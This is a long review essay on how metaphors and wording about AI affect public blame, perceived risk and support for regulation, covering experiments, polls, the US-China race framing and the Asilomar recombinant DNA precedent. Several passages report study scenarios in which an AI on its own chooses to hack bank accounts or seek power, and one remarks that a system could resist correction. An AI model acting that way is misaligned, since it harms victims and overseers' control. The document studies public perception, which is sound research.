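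The result for loss of control is harder to interpret because the questions changed between the two surveys. The first survey used fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second used stronger ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, probably because the statements were stronger. The drop was 0.14 points among those who read about AI's dangers, 0.29 and 0.41 in the two language-model groups, and 0.69 and 0.75 in the two recommendation-system groups. Hou and colleagues compared the danger group only with its own earlier answers, so their check could not separate the effect of the text from the effect of the stronger statements. The differences between groups suggest that what people read did affect their answers, but the planned check did not establish this. The comparison between the two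 wordings avoids the problem because both groups answered the same questions.

The strength of the evidence for "no effect" also depends on how large the researchers assumed a typical effect would be. When they halved that size, 24 of the 26 results for the separate technologies still leaned towards no effect, but the number reaching the threshold of 3 fell from 17 to 5. The study is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

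The published averages and p-values allow a rough estimate of which effects this study rules out. For loss of control, the 95 percent confidence interval around the pooled difference of 0.03 points runs from about −0.1 to 0.15 points. Relative to how much individuals' answers changed, that is an effect size between about −0.1 and 0.2. The average effect of metaphorical words in the political experiments (0.04) and the overall average (0.11) are both well inside this range. If anthropomorphic wording works about as well as the average metaphor, this study would probably not have detected its effect.

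The texts were also calmer than public argument about AI safety. In them, a model "understands" a sentence or a recommendation system "powers" someone's experience of the internet, and nothing implies that the system might want something its owners don't. The study therefore tests whether human-like verbs make people more worried in general, not whether threatening metaphors do. Participants read the texts once and answered straight away, whereas people may come across such language every day for years. The survey also had no questions about support for regulation, so it cannot show whether wording directly affects policy preferences.

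Hou and colleagues also tested whether readers adopt anthropomorphic language themselves, by asking them to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. For texts about language models, they found strong evidence that the anthropomorphic version did not make readers' descriptions more anthropomorphic (BF01 of 18). The result for texts about recommendation systems was inconclusive. The researchers report strong evidence that the danger text increased anthropomorphic language, but the Bayes factor they give (BF10 of 2.67) is inconclusive by their own thresholds.

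### Robots, machines and tools

Experiments on blame usually describe one accident and ask about the machine involved. For *Hazardous machinery* (2023), Dawtry and Callan wrote 24 short accounts of accidents in factories, hospitals and other places. In one account, a metal rod impaled a worker in the shoulder as he or she repaired a conveyor belt. "An autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod in one version, and "a fabrication machine" was moving it in the other. The versions were otherwise identical, and neither included anything about what the robot or machine had decided.

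In the first experiment, 145 participants each read eight accounts, four with a robot and four with a machine. They blamed robots 0.29 points more than machines on a seven-point scale. A second experiment, with 143 people, found a difference of 0.35 points. In both, people also credited robots with more agency, meaning abilities such as self-control and influencing events, but not with more feelings. In the first experiment, the label made no significant difference to how much people blamed the manager responsible for safety.

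This is good evidence that a short description can lead people to blame a machine more without blaming a person less. But a reader could reasonably take "autonomous" as information about what the machine can do, not just as another name for it. Participants also saw both labels, which may have drawn their attention to the contrast. Showing each person only one label would test whether the effect depends on seeing both.

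Describing a system as an agent can also redistribute responsibility among people. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) discusses a portrait made with AI that sold at Christie's in 2018 for $432,500. In the paper's second study, some participants read about an AI that an artist used as a tool, and others read about an AI artist that acted on its own. Those who read the agent version gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who developed it, and less to the human artist. When dividing up prize money or a fine, they also gave a larger share to the technologist and a smaller one to the artist.

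This complicates the common worry that anthropomorphic language makes people seem less responsible for what AI does. It may make the user seem less responsible but the developer more so. In both versions, people still held the artist more responsible than the other humans. Epstein and colleagues point out that their two descriptions differed in what the AI did as well as in the language, so they cannot say which difference caused the shift.

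People can also call something a tool and still blame it. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver with an AI assistant that only gave warnings, either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. In every condition, participants strongly agreed that the AI was a tool. But when there was a crash, they rated the AI's responsibility 47 points higher, on a scale from −100 to 100, if it had been active than if it had been switched off, and rated the driver's 28 points lower. They still held the driver more responsible than the AI. When an active assistant helped prevent a crash, they gave it about as much credit as they gave the driver.

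In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues removed the AI label from the warning system. Participants no longer rated the system as more responsible for a crash when it was active. This suggests that people blame a system more when it is labelled "AI", whether or not anyone calls it an agent. But the comparison is between two separate studies, so differences between their participants could have contributed. The driver's responsibility rating also fell by 17 points in the follow-up, although the drop was not significant in the main statistical model. The AI label may therefore increase blame for the device more than it reduces blame for the driver.

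Not every experiment on blame has found an effect of wording. In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform whose wrong medical advice cost a user money. One group read a humanised description of the AI adviser and another read a mechanical one, but the description made no significant difference to responsibility or trust. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human mattered more, and participants blamed the human less.

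### Who chose the harmful act

These label effects are small compared with the effect of changing the facts. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told people in Britain and the United States about an AI that hacked bank accounts. In some versions a person ordered the crime (misuse), and in others the AI did something its user hadn't asked for (misalignment). Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

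| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek power and to get money by hacking | 49 | 73 |

Whoever chose the illegal method got most of the blame. Whether the AI also chose the goal made little difference, even though an AI that chooses its own goals resembles the popular image of an AI with ambitions. The AI's blame rose by about 25 percent of the scale when it, rather than the user, chose the method. In the other study, the "autonomous robot" label raised the AI's blame by about 5 percent of the scale, although the two studies used different questions and scenarios.

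However, people blamed humans more than AIs. In another experiment, the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. A human who was told only to make money and chose to hack accounts scored 94 for blame, 20 points more than an AI that made the same choice. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, people blamed the human more, whichever role the human had.

Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to both cases. In the misuse case, the developer had found the hacking ability in tests but released the system anyway; in the misalignment case, the developer had skipped the tests. People saw the developer as a major cause in both cases. Adding the developer reduced the responsibility they assigned to the user but had little effect on their view of the AI. As in the art experiment, responsibility seems to shift between the user and the developer more than between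 either of them and the AI.

Their last experiment comes closer to changing only the description. It presented the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. In the misalignment case, the user's average rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although the user had given the same innocuous instruction. The agentic tool was rated 78, almost as high as the whole AI had been before. A more technical description of the system appeared to make its user look less responsible. Participants for the two versions were recruited in separate rounds, so this effect needs a direct test.

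People can instead assign more responsibility to a human who works beside an AI. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants imagined that a two-member team at a bank had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which member caused it. They held a human more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. The difference was 7 to 14 points out of 100, and it appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human.

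Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see an AI as less free than a human colleague to act differently, so they expect the human to take charge. Differences in perceived mind did not explain the result. The studies were not preregistered. They also compared an AI with a human partner, so they do not show how people respond when the same AI is called a "teammate" rather than a "tool".

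This can be true even if people blame robots more than machines, provided they place AI between an ordinary machine and a person. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) found ratings that roughly fit this. Among 14 AI systems, a self-driving Tesla scored highest for moral agency, about level with a chimpanzee and below a corporation or an adult human. A label that suggests more autonomy than a machine has may therefore increase the blame an AI receives, while a comparison with a human colleague reduces its share.

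### Autonomy, sentience and perceived threat

Autonomy may also make AI seem more dangerous, but the evidence suggests a weaker effect. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) separated autonomy from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. In four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. The autonomous version could turn itself on and change its own goals, and the sentient version had moods and enjoyed a cool breeze. Other versions had both capacities or neither.

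In the first experiment, the autonomy description raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100. It raised the perceived harmfulness of AI in general by only about half a point on a seven-point scale (d = 0.28). The effect was in the same direction in two later experiments, but in the largest, with 1,451 people, the effect was equivalent to a d of only about 0.11. Autonomy had no significant effect on support for bans on advanced AI in any of the three experiments that tested it.

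Describing AI as sentient had inconsistent effects on perceived harm and support for bans. It increased both in one experiment, reduced support for bans but left perceived harm unchanged in the next, and affected neither in the last. Reading about an AI with feelings more reliably made people think that AI deserved moral consideration.

In all four experiments, people who saw AI as more harmful were also more likely to support bans (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58), but a small increase in perceived harm did not produce a detectable increase in support for bans. The policy questions were limited because they covered matters such as a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", which someone could oppose while wanting strict safety rules for companies. The descriptions also gave Corion different abilities, so the experiments did not test wording alone. Stating outright that an AI sets its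 own goals had little effect on perceived harm, so a verb that only hints at this will probably have less.

### Why blame might be easier to move than perceived risk

The experiments suggest that wording affects blame more readily than general views of AI's dangers. This comparison is tentative because it relies on different studies. Hou and colleagues also measured responsibility and found no effect on it, and the 2019 meta-analysis of political metaphors grouped beliefs about threat and blame together.

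One possible reason is that autonomy matters more to blame than to danger. People usually blame someone who could have acted otherwise, so a word that implies choice is directly relevant to blame. Danger depends on much else, including what the system can do, what it can reach and who is using it. A runaway lorry, for example, is dangerous without choosing anything. Dawtry and Callan's experiments offer some support for this explanation. In the first two, people who credited a machine with more agency also blamed it more. In a third, people attributed more agency to a more sophisticated military robot and blamed it more for a civilian's death. But the first two measured agency instead of varying it separately, the third changed the robot's abilities, and none of them compared blame with perceived risk.

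Another explanation is that the blame studies put the label and the question much closer together. Dawtry and Callan's participants read about a "robot" and then rated it, answering questions that also used the word. Hou and colleagues' participants read general articles about AI and then judged unrelated incidents, all described in the same neutral terms. People may also have firmer opinions about AI's effect on society than about an accident in an imaginary factory. None of these studies tested either explanation by varying the distance between label and question or by comparing people with strong and weak prior views.

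The difference could also come from the measurements. Rating a robot's blame for several accidents on a seven-point scale can reveal a shift that a three-way ranking would hide. To test this, researchers would need to describe one incident in two ways and ask the same people about blame, future danger and support for a specific rule, on comparable scales.

None of the experiments described here varied "escape", "rogue" or "contained", so their results cannot be assumed to apply to those words. "Rogue" implies a choice, so it might increase blame for the AI, as "autonomous robot" does. "Escape" implies a barrier and a guard, so it might increase blame for the company that ran the test, or demand for stronger barriers. A fair test would give every reader the same account of what the system did and where its software was running. It would also include a literal version that people find as serious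 as the metaphors, which "problem" in the crime experiments was not. Researchers would need about 1,300 people for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, the average for political metaphors.

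## Surveys and message tests on AI risk and regulation

Researchers have tested how people respond to descriptions of AI and have asked people to describe it themselves. They have also run message tests on AI's risks and on regulation.

### The metaphors people choose for AI

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. Participants answered the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" by completing a sentence that began "AI is like". Excluding answers that seemed to be written by ChatGPT left 11,790 metaphors.

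The researchers grouped the answers using software that represents the meaning of each one as a list of numbers and puts similar lists together. This produced 50 groups, which they discussed and merged into 20. These 20 covered about 90 percent of the answers.

The most common metaphors were a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10 percent), a brain (10 percent), a search engine (9 percent), an assistant (8 percent), a robot (8 percent) and a computer (7 percent). Four percent of people chose a genie or a similar magical being, 2 percent a friend and 1 percent a god. Fifty-seven people, or 0.5 percent, called AI a thief.

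The metaphors common in arguments about AI's dangers do not seem to be the first that come to people's minds. Escape, explosion and race are not among the 20 groups. "Assistant" is the closest to "agent". The closest to an explosion is "lifeform" (2 percent), which includes plants and other things that grow, potentially beyond human control. The question was about how AI works, which invites comparisons with tools and brains more than with events, so people may still think of AI as something that can escape.

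Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like each metaphor was by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent. They also scored answers for warmth by how close their meaning was to words for warm or cold qualities. The warmth score rose by 41 percent, while a similar score for competence fell by 8 percent. Several major AI models were released during the same period and use of AI assistants grew rapidly, so people may have been describing different products by the end.

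Participants also said how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Those who called AI a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. But the choice of metaphor explained little. Age, gender, race, the date and how often people used AI accounted for 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3 percent, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness another 6 percent. The figures for willingness to use AI were slightly lower.

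These correlations cannot show that a metaphor caused an attitude. Calling AI a thief might make someone distrust it, but an illustrator might also call it a thief because she already distrusts it for imitating her work. When someone compares AI to a helpful fairy godmother, the warmth score also partly measures the same attitude as the trust questions. Group differences are another reason for caution, since women used more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, whereas older people used more of them than younger people and trusted it more.

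Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not support causal conclusions. They still warn designers that figurative language may affect how people behave, and suggest that "tool" may describe AI more accurately than "genie" or "god". That advice may be sensible, but it needs support from experiments that assign metaphors at random.

### Perceived risk, support for regulation and support for a specific rule

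Message tests assign texts to people at random, so they can show that a text changed people's answers. The policy implications depend on what people were asked. A text may change how dangerous they think AI is, whether they want the government to regulate it at all, or whether they would accept a particular rule once they know its drawbacks. Reports of such studies often don't distinguish between these three results.

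*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about regulatory options, asks people whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to society and then, separately, whether they agree that AI "requires regulation". Someone could see AI as a risk, agree that it requires regulation, and still oppose a licence for every new model if licensing would delay a useful medical program.

An experiment in May 2024 with about 3,000 Americans shows how much the results can differ. All participants read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. One group also read a 426-word mock news article about how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Another read an article of similar length on the same subjects that warned of harms, for example that students might no longer learn to write. The table shows how far each group's average differed from the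 control group's on seven-point scales.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life be positive? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits of developing AI outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is it for the federal government to regulate AI's development? | No significant change | +0.21 |
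| Should scientists understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

The article on risks changed views of the balance between benefits and risks about three times as much as it changed views on regulation. The article on benefits made people more hopeful about AI but did not significantly reduce support for federal regulation. The regulation question did not mention a particular rule or any cost, so the increase of 0.21 points is not evidence of support for any actual bill.

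The comparison with the control group is also flawed. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on either article, but the control group had no article to read. Impatient people therefore remained mainly in the control group, which may explain some of the differences.

Shorter messages seem to have less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many problems. Others read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". The two groups differed slightly in their support for AI (d = 0.17), but neither differed significantly from people who read no such sentence. The researchers call the warning a "Pandora's box" frame, but participants never saw those words, so the experiment tested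 a claim about danger rather than the metaphor.

Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures of a Terminator robot and other menacing AIs from films. The pictures alone made no significant difference. Support was lowest (2.22 on a scale from 0 to 4) among people who saw the menacing pictures with the warning, and highest (2.70) among people who saw pictures of familiar voice assistants with the hopeful sentence. This suggests film images may reinforce an argument about danger but have little effect without one.

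A master's dissertation compared fearful and hopeful messages. It divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article on how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article increased perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9 percent rated the risk to human existence as "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month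 pause in some AI development.

These results suggest why perceived risk and support for regulation don't always rise together. People who read the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work, and found the article more credible. Someone who thinks a disaster is likely but that no law could prevent it has little reason to support a law. But the researcher did not assign people's feelings or beliefs about regulation at random, so this explanation relies on correlations. The study also used only one article of each kind, so a difference between the articles other than emotion could have produced the results.

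The question about a pause came closest to testing a specific measure with its costs, because it included a short overview of arguments about the proposal. The question about a federal agency described a specific institution, but people did not have to weigh it against slower innovation or higher prices.

### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about the dangers of AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them give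 every message a high score.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is ineffective with every demographic group, although in their results it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced choice shows which message people prefer, not whether any message changes their opinion. Even the lowest-ranked message could make people more worried than no message would; the fearful article in the 1,200-person study had that effect. The test also had no control group, and it relied on people's judgments of what would make them act instead of measuring what they did. Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could lower the theme's average a lot. This happened with mental health, where one message described AI as a good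 therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real.

The researchers, who want to mobilise the public, suggest that existential risk scored low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test did not measure any of them. Some evidence also complicates the case for campaigning on jobs. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely linked the risk to their own job with political action and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

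A related dispute is whether stories about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to a summary by DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments that showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different accounts of AI's risks. Participants' concern about present problems remained high even after dramatic warnings. Hoes, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, says people consistently ranked threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss above doom.

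This is good evidence against the idea that individual readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of one danger displaces fear of another. It fits the October 2025 message test, in which everyday harms were also more compelling than extinction. But critics who complain of distraction are also concerned about research money, news coverage and legislators' time, which are limited even if worry is not. An experiment on readers cannot show how institutions divide these resources. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes's co-author draws the more modest conclusion that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

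People can also worry about AI without treating it as a priority. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Yet respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. That ranking predates the AI security incidents of 2026 and may have changed since.

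### Definitions and metaphors tested for advocates

Some campaigners want to make AI's dangers more vivid, while others want to calm fears of a machine takeover and draw attention to discrimination. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends ways to do the latter, based on surveys, interviews and focus groups. It was published by the FrameWorks Institute, a Washington non-profit that advises advocates on language. The report came out in May 2026, but its survey experiments, with 7,867 American adults, ran from July 2022 to March 2023. Most people first encountered ChatGPT during or after that period.

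The institute recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it isn't conscious in the way humans are. In a pilot survey, 250 people answered nine questions about AI before and after reading one of five such definitions. Average understanding improved, and 21 percent said theirs had changed. But everyone read a definition, so the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. In interviews and focus groups, people who had feared that AI might take over seemed reassured.

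The reassurance is of doubtful benefit. Telling people that an AI system isn't conscious doesn't show that humans can control it, because a system can break into a computer or resist correction without being conscious. The definition also leaves out systems that act on what they find. It may correct the mistaken belief that current AI must have a human-like mind, but encourage the mistaken belief that a system without one cannot get out of control.

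The FrameWorks Institute also has mixed views on the tool metaphor. It reports that because people see AI as an objective tool, they blame harm on individual "bad actors" who use it and underestimate the need to regulate the industry. But it also wants people to see AI as a tool that humans design and can control. It tries to reconcile these positions by asking advocates to describe the people involved at each stage, from choosing the data to interpreting the results.

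Based on its tests, the institute recommends saying that AI "echoes" or "amplifies" the biases in its data. In the main experiments, the control group read nothing, and everyone else read a short text for at least 30 seconds. Among people who read a text with the echo metaphor and a passage about the power of a few people, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5 percent higher than in the control group. Without that passage, it was only 1.75 percent higher, which was not statistically significant. Among people who read the amplification text, agreement that AI is unbiased was about 4 percent lower than in the control group.

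This is weak evidence for the metaphors themselves, because each text also explained that AI reflects a biased society. The third experiment used pairs of texts that were almost identical except that one said "echo" where the other said "amplify". Comparing the texts within each pair would have been a better test, but the analysis compared each text only with the control group. The three experiments also tested 32 texts in total. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would be expected to produce one or two significant results for each outcome measured on all 32.

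The FrameWorks Institute asked about specific policies, such as independent audits of training data and a new federal department for AI. It told respondents that some of these might involve higher taxes, a warning that is rare in this research. However, the results it published in support of its recommendations cover people's understanding of bias and of human involvement in AI, with no figures for how any text affected support for the policies. In interviews, some participants suggested more government regulation after hearing the amplification metaphor, but that is different from accepting a rule and its cost.

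### An experiment with state legislators

Legislators' responses also matter because they write most laws. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages, all of which invited them to an online seminar about AI.

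Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A control email gave only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the seminar, or attended it.

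Legislators who received a story were 30 percent more likely to engage than those who received the control email, and expert information worked about as well. Legislators of both parties engaged as much with messages about ethics and social effects as with messages about economics and international competition. The researchers had expected economic arguments to do better because officials often discuss AI as a source of innovation.

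The experiment shows what can get a legislator's attention, an early step in making policy, but not whether a story changes a legislator's vote or view of AI's risks. Some clicks may also come from assistants who manage the inbox. Legislators engaged more if their state had not yet passed laws on AI, or if their legislature had more staff and resources. A story may therefore matter most where opinions and laws are unsettled, although the legislatures that most need information may have the least time to read it.

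### The race metaphor

In American politics, one of the most common metaphors for AI policy is a race with China. In this metaphor, both countries are heading for the same finish line and only one can win, so speed matters most and a safety rule looks like a handicap for the country that adopts it. The metaphor leaves out the possibility that the technology could harm both countries, or that they could agree to slow down.

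*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes an early experiment on this subject. As *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, all the participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Three groups then read one more message each:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
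- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to cooperate with China even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05).

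The messages had little effect, with one exception. The warning that quoted Musk reduced agreement with military investment, by 27 percent according to the chapter. The warning that quoted Hawking described the same danger but had no such effect. The Musk result is not strong evidence, because the similar warning did not reproduce it and it was only one of six comparisons. The small effects of the other messages are still informative, because few message tests state the cost of each policy. The test cannot show the effect of the race metaphor, because even the control group read about an "arms race".

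Politicians and companies have used the metaphor heavily since then. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says American fears of losing the race began in 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the White House's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests such as faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules.

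Officials have used the race metaphor to support opposite policies, depending on what they thought winning meant. President Biden's officials restricted exports of advanced chips to slow China down. David Sacks, President Trump's first AI adviser, argued that the United States would win by having the world run on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips rather than Chinese ones.

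Transformer also disputes that both countries are racing towards the same goal. China's main AI strategy concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. However, China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they are pursuing it. The article's author also co-wrote a paper criticising the race story. The article's examples show that companies used the metaphor when asking for favourable policies, but not that officials would have decided differently without it.

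The White House officially adopted the race metaphor in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, which begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public agrees. In spring 2025, 37 percent of 2,000 Americans gave the importance of US leadership in AI the highest possible score. But respondents rated leadership by itself, without having to weigh it against anything they might give up for it.

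Polls give a different impression when people have to choose between priorities. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on surveys by the polling company Change Research. In April 2026, most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. In the company's March 2025 survey, however, majorities also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress.

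In June 2026, the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* found less enthusiasm for American leadership than RAND had, although the two surveys used different scales.

| Survey | Question | Cost stated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | None | 72% gave at least 6 |
| Swartz, March 2025 | Should AI rules be stricter? | US companies become less competitive | Majority for stricter rules |
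| Swartz, April 2026 | Should AI rules be stricter? | The US may lose its lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it that the US leads in AI? | None | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |

Pew Research Center found that 54 percent of Republicans considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The share was 56 percent among people aged 65 and over, more than twice the share among adults under 30. Only 12 percent of Americans thought the United States was ahead in developing AI, while 36 percent thought China was, so support for stricter rules does not seem to depend on believing that the American lead is secure.

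These polls give some support to politicians who say that the public wants the United States to lead in AI, but not to those who infer that the public wants fewer rules. However, "stricter rules" can mean many things, and losing a national lead is a remote harm for most people. Support might be lower for a specific rule that made a product they use more expensive or delayed its release. None of these polls varied the word "race" either. A pollster could test its effect by describing the same proposal and the same drawbacks to everyone, but telling only half of them that the United States is in a race.

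## Historical cases of metaphors in technology policy

Experiments can show that a metaphor changes questionnaire answers, but nobody can randomly assign metaphors to governments, so only historical evidence can show whether one has ever changed a law or a research programme. Most accounts report that officials described a new technology in a certain way and then adopted a policy that suited the description. This is weak evidence that the metaphor influenced the policy, because officials may have chosen the description to sell a policy they already wanted, or the description may simply have been true.

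### What a case must show

A metaphor counts as a cause of a decision only if the case meets four conditions:

1. The metaphor came before the decision. One that first appears in speeches defending a finished policy cannot have produced it.
2. The people who made the decision used the metaphor in their reasoning. Judgments, minutes and drafts are better evidence of this than headlines.
3. Rival explanations, such as money, military interests, legal powers or the plain facts of the danger, are weaker.
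4. A similar case with a different metaphor went differently.

The fourth condition takes the place of a control group. It is the hardest to meet because two countries or two technologies never differ only in how people describe them. A metaphor may still have mattered in a case that fails the test, but historians cannot show that it did.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human intestine. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. He wanted Berg to use a virus that could not grow in "a bug that grows in your gut" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). In July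 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA from other viruses or from plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

"Escape" literally described the danger. *Trust in Science* explains that microbes are small and hard to handle, and that they can multiply and spread in a suitable environment. Researchers still moved cultures by sucking them into a tube, with only a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths. A bacterium could leave the building on someone's hands and reproduce elsewhere, even though it had no intention of escaping.

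About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether and how to resume recombinant DNA research. The organising committee's final report, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), records their agreement that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and describes four levels of containment.

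| Level | Type of experiment | Main physical measures | Bacteria, plasmids and viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | New kinds of organism that are unlikely to be more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
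| Moderate | A real chance of significant disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

The committee expected biological barriers to contribute most to containment, although the word "escape" suggests physical measures such as air locks and filters. The biological barriers were bacteria too delicate to survive in nature, combined with plasmids or viruses that could grow only in particular hosts. The Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on the idea, and Fredrickson describes a group of virus specialists who worked late that night to design a safer virus.

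Physical and biological barriers reinforce each other. Suppose an organism has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping a laboratory and a one in a million chance of surviving if it does. The chance of both is one in a billion. Better biological barriers could therefore justify less demanding physical ones. The committee still advised against some experiments at any containment level, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

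The day after the conference, a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of recombinant DNA research, adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. Fredrickson, the NIH director, issued full guidelines in June 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1, the least restrictive, to P4, and set separate requirements for biological containment. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that these rules originally bound only researchers with NIH money. Other federal agencies then imposed them on the researchers they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily. Members of Congress proposed bills ranging from licences to a total moratorium, but none became law.

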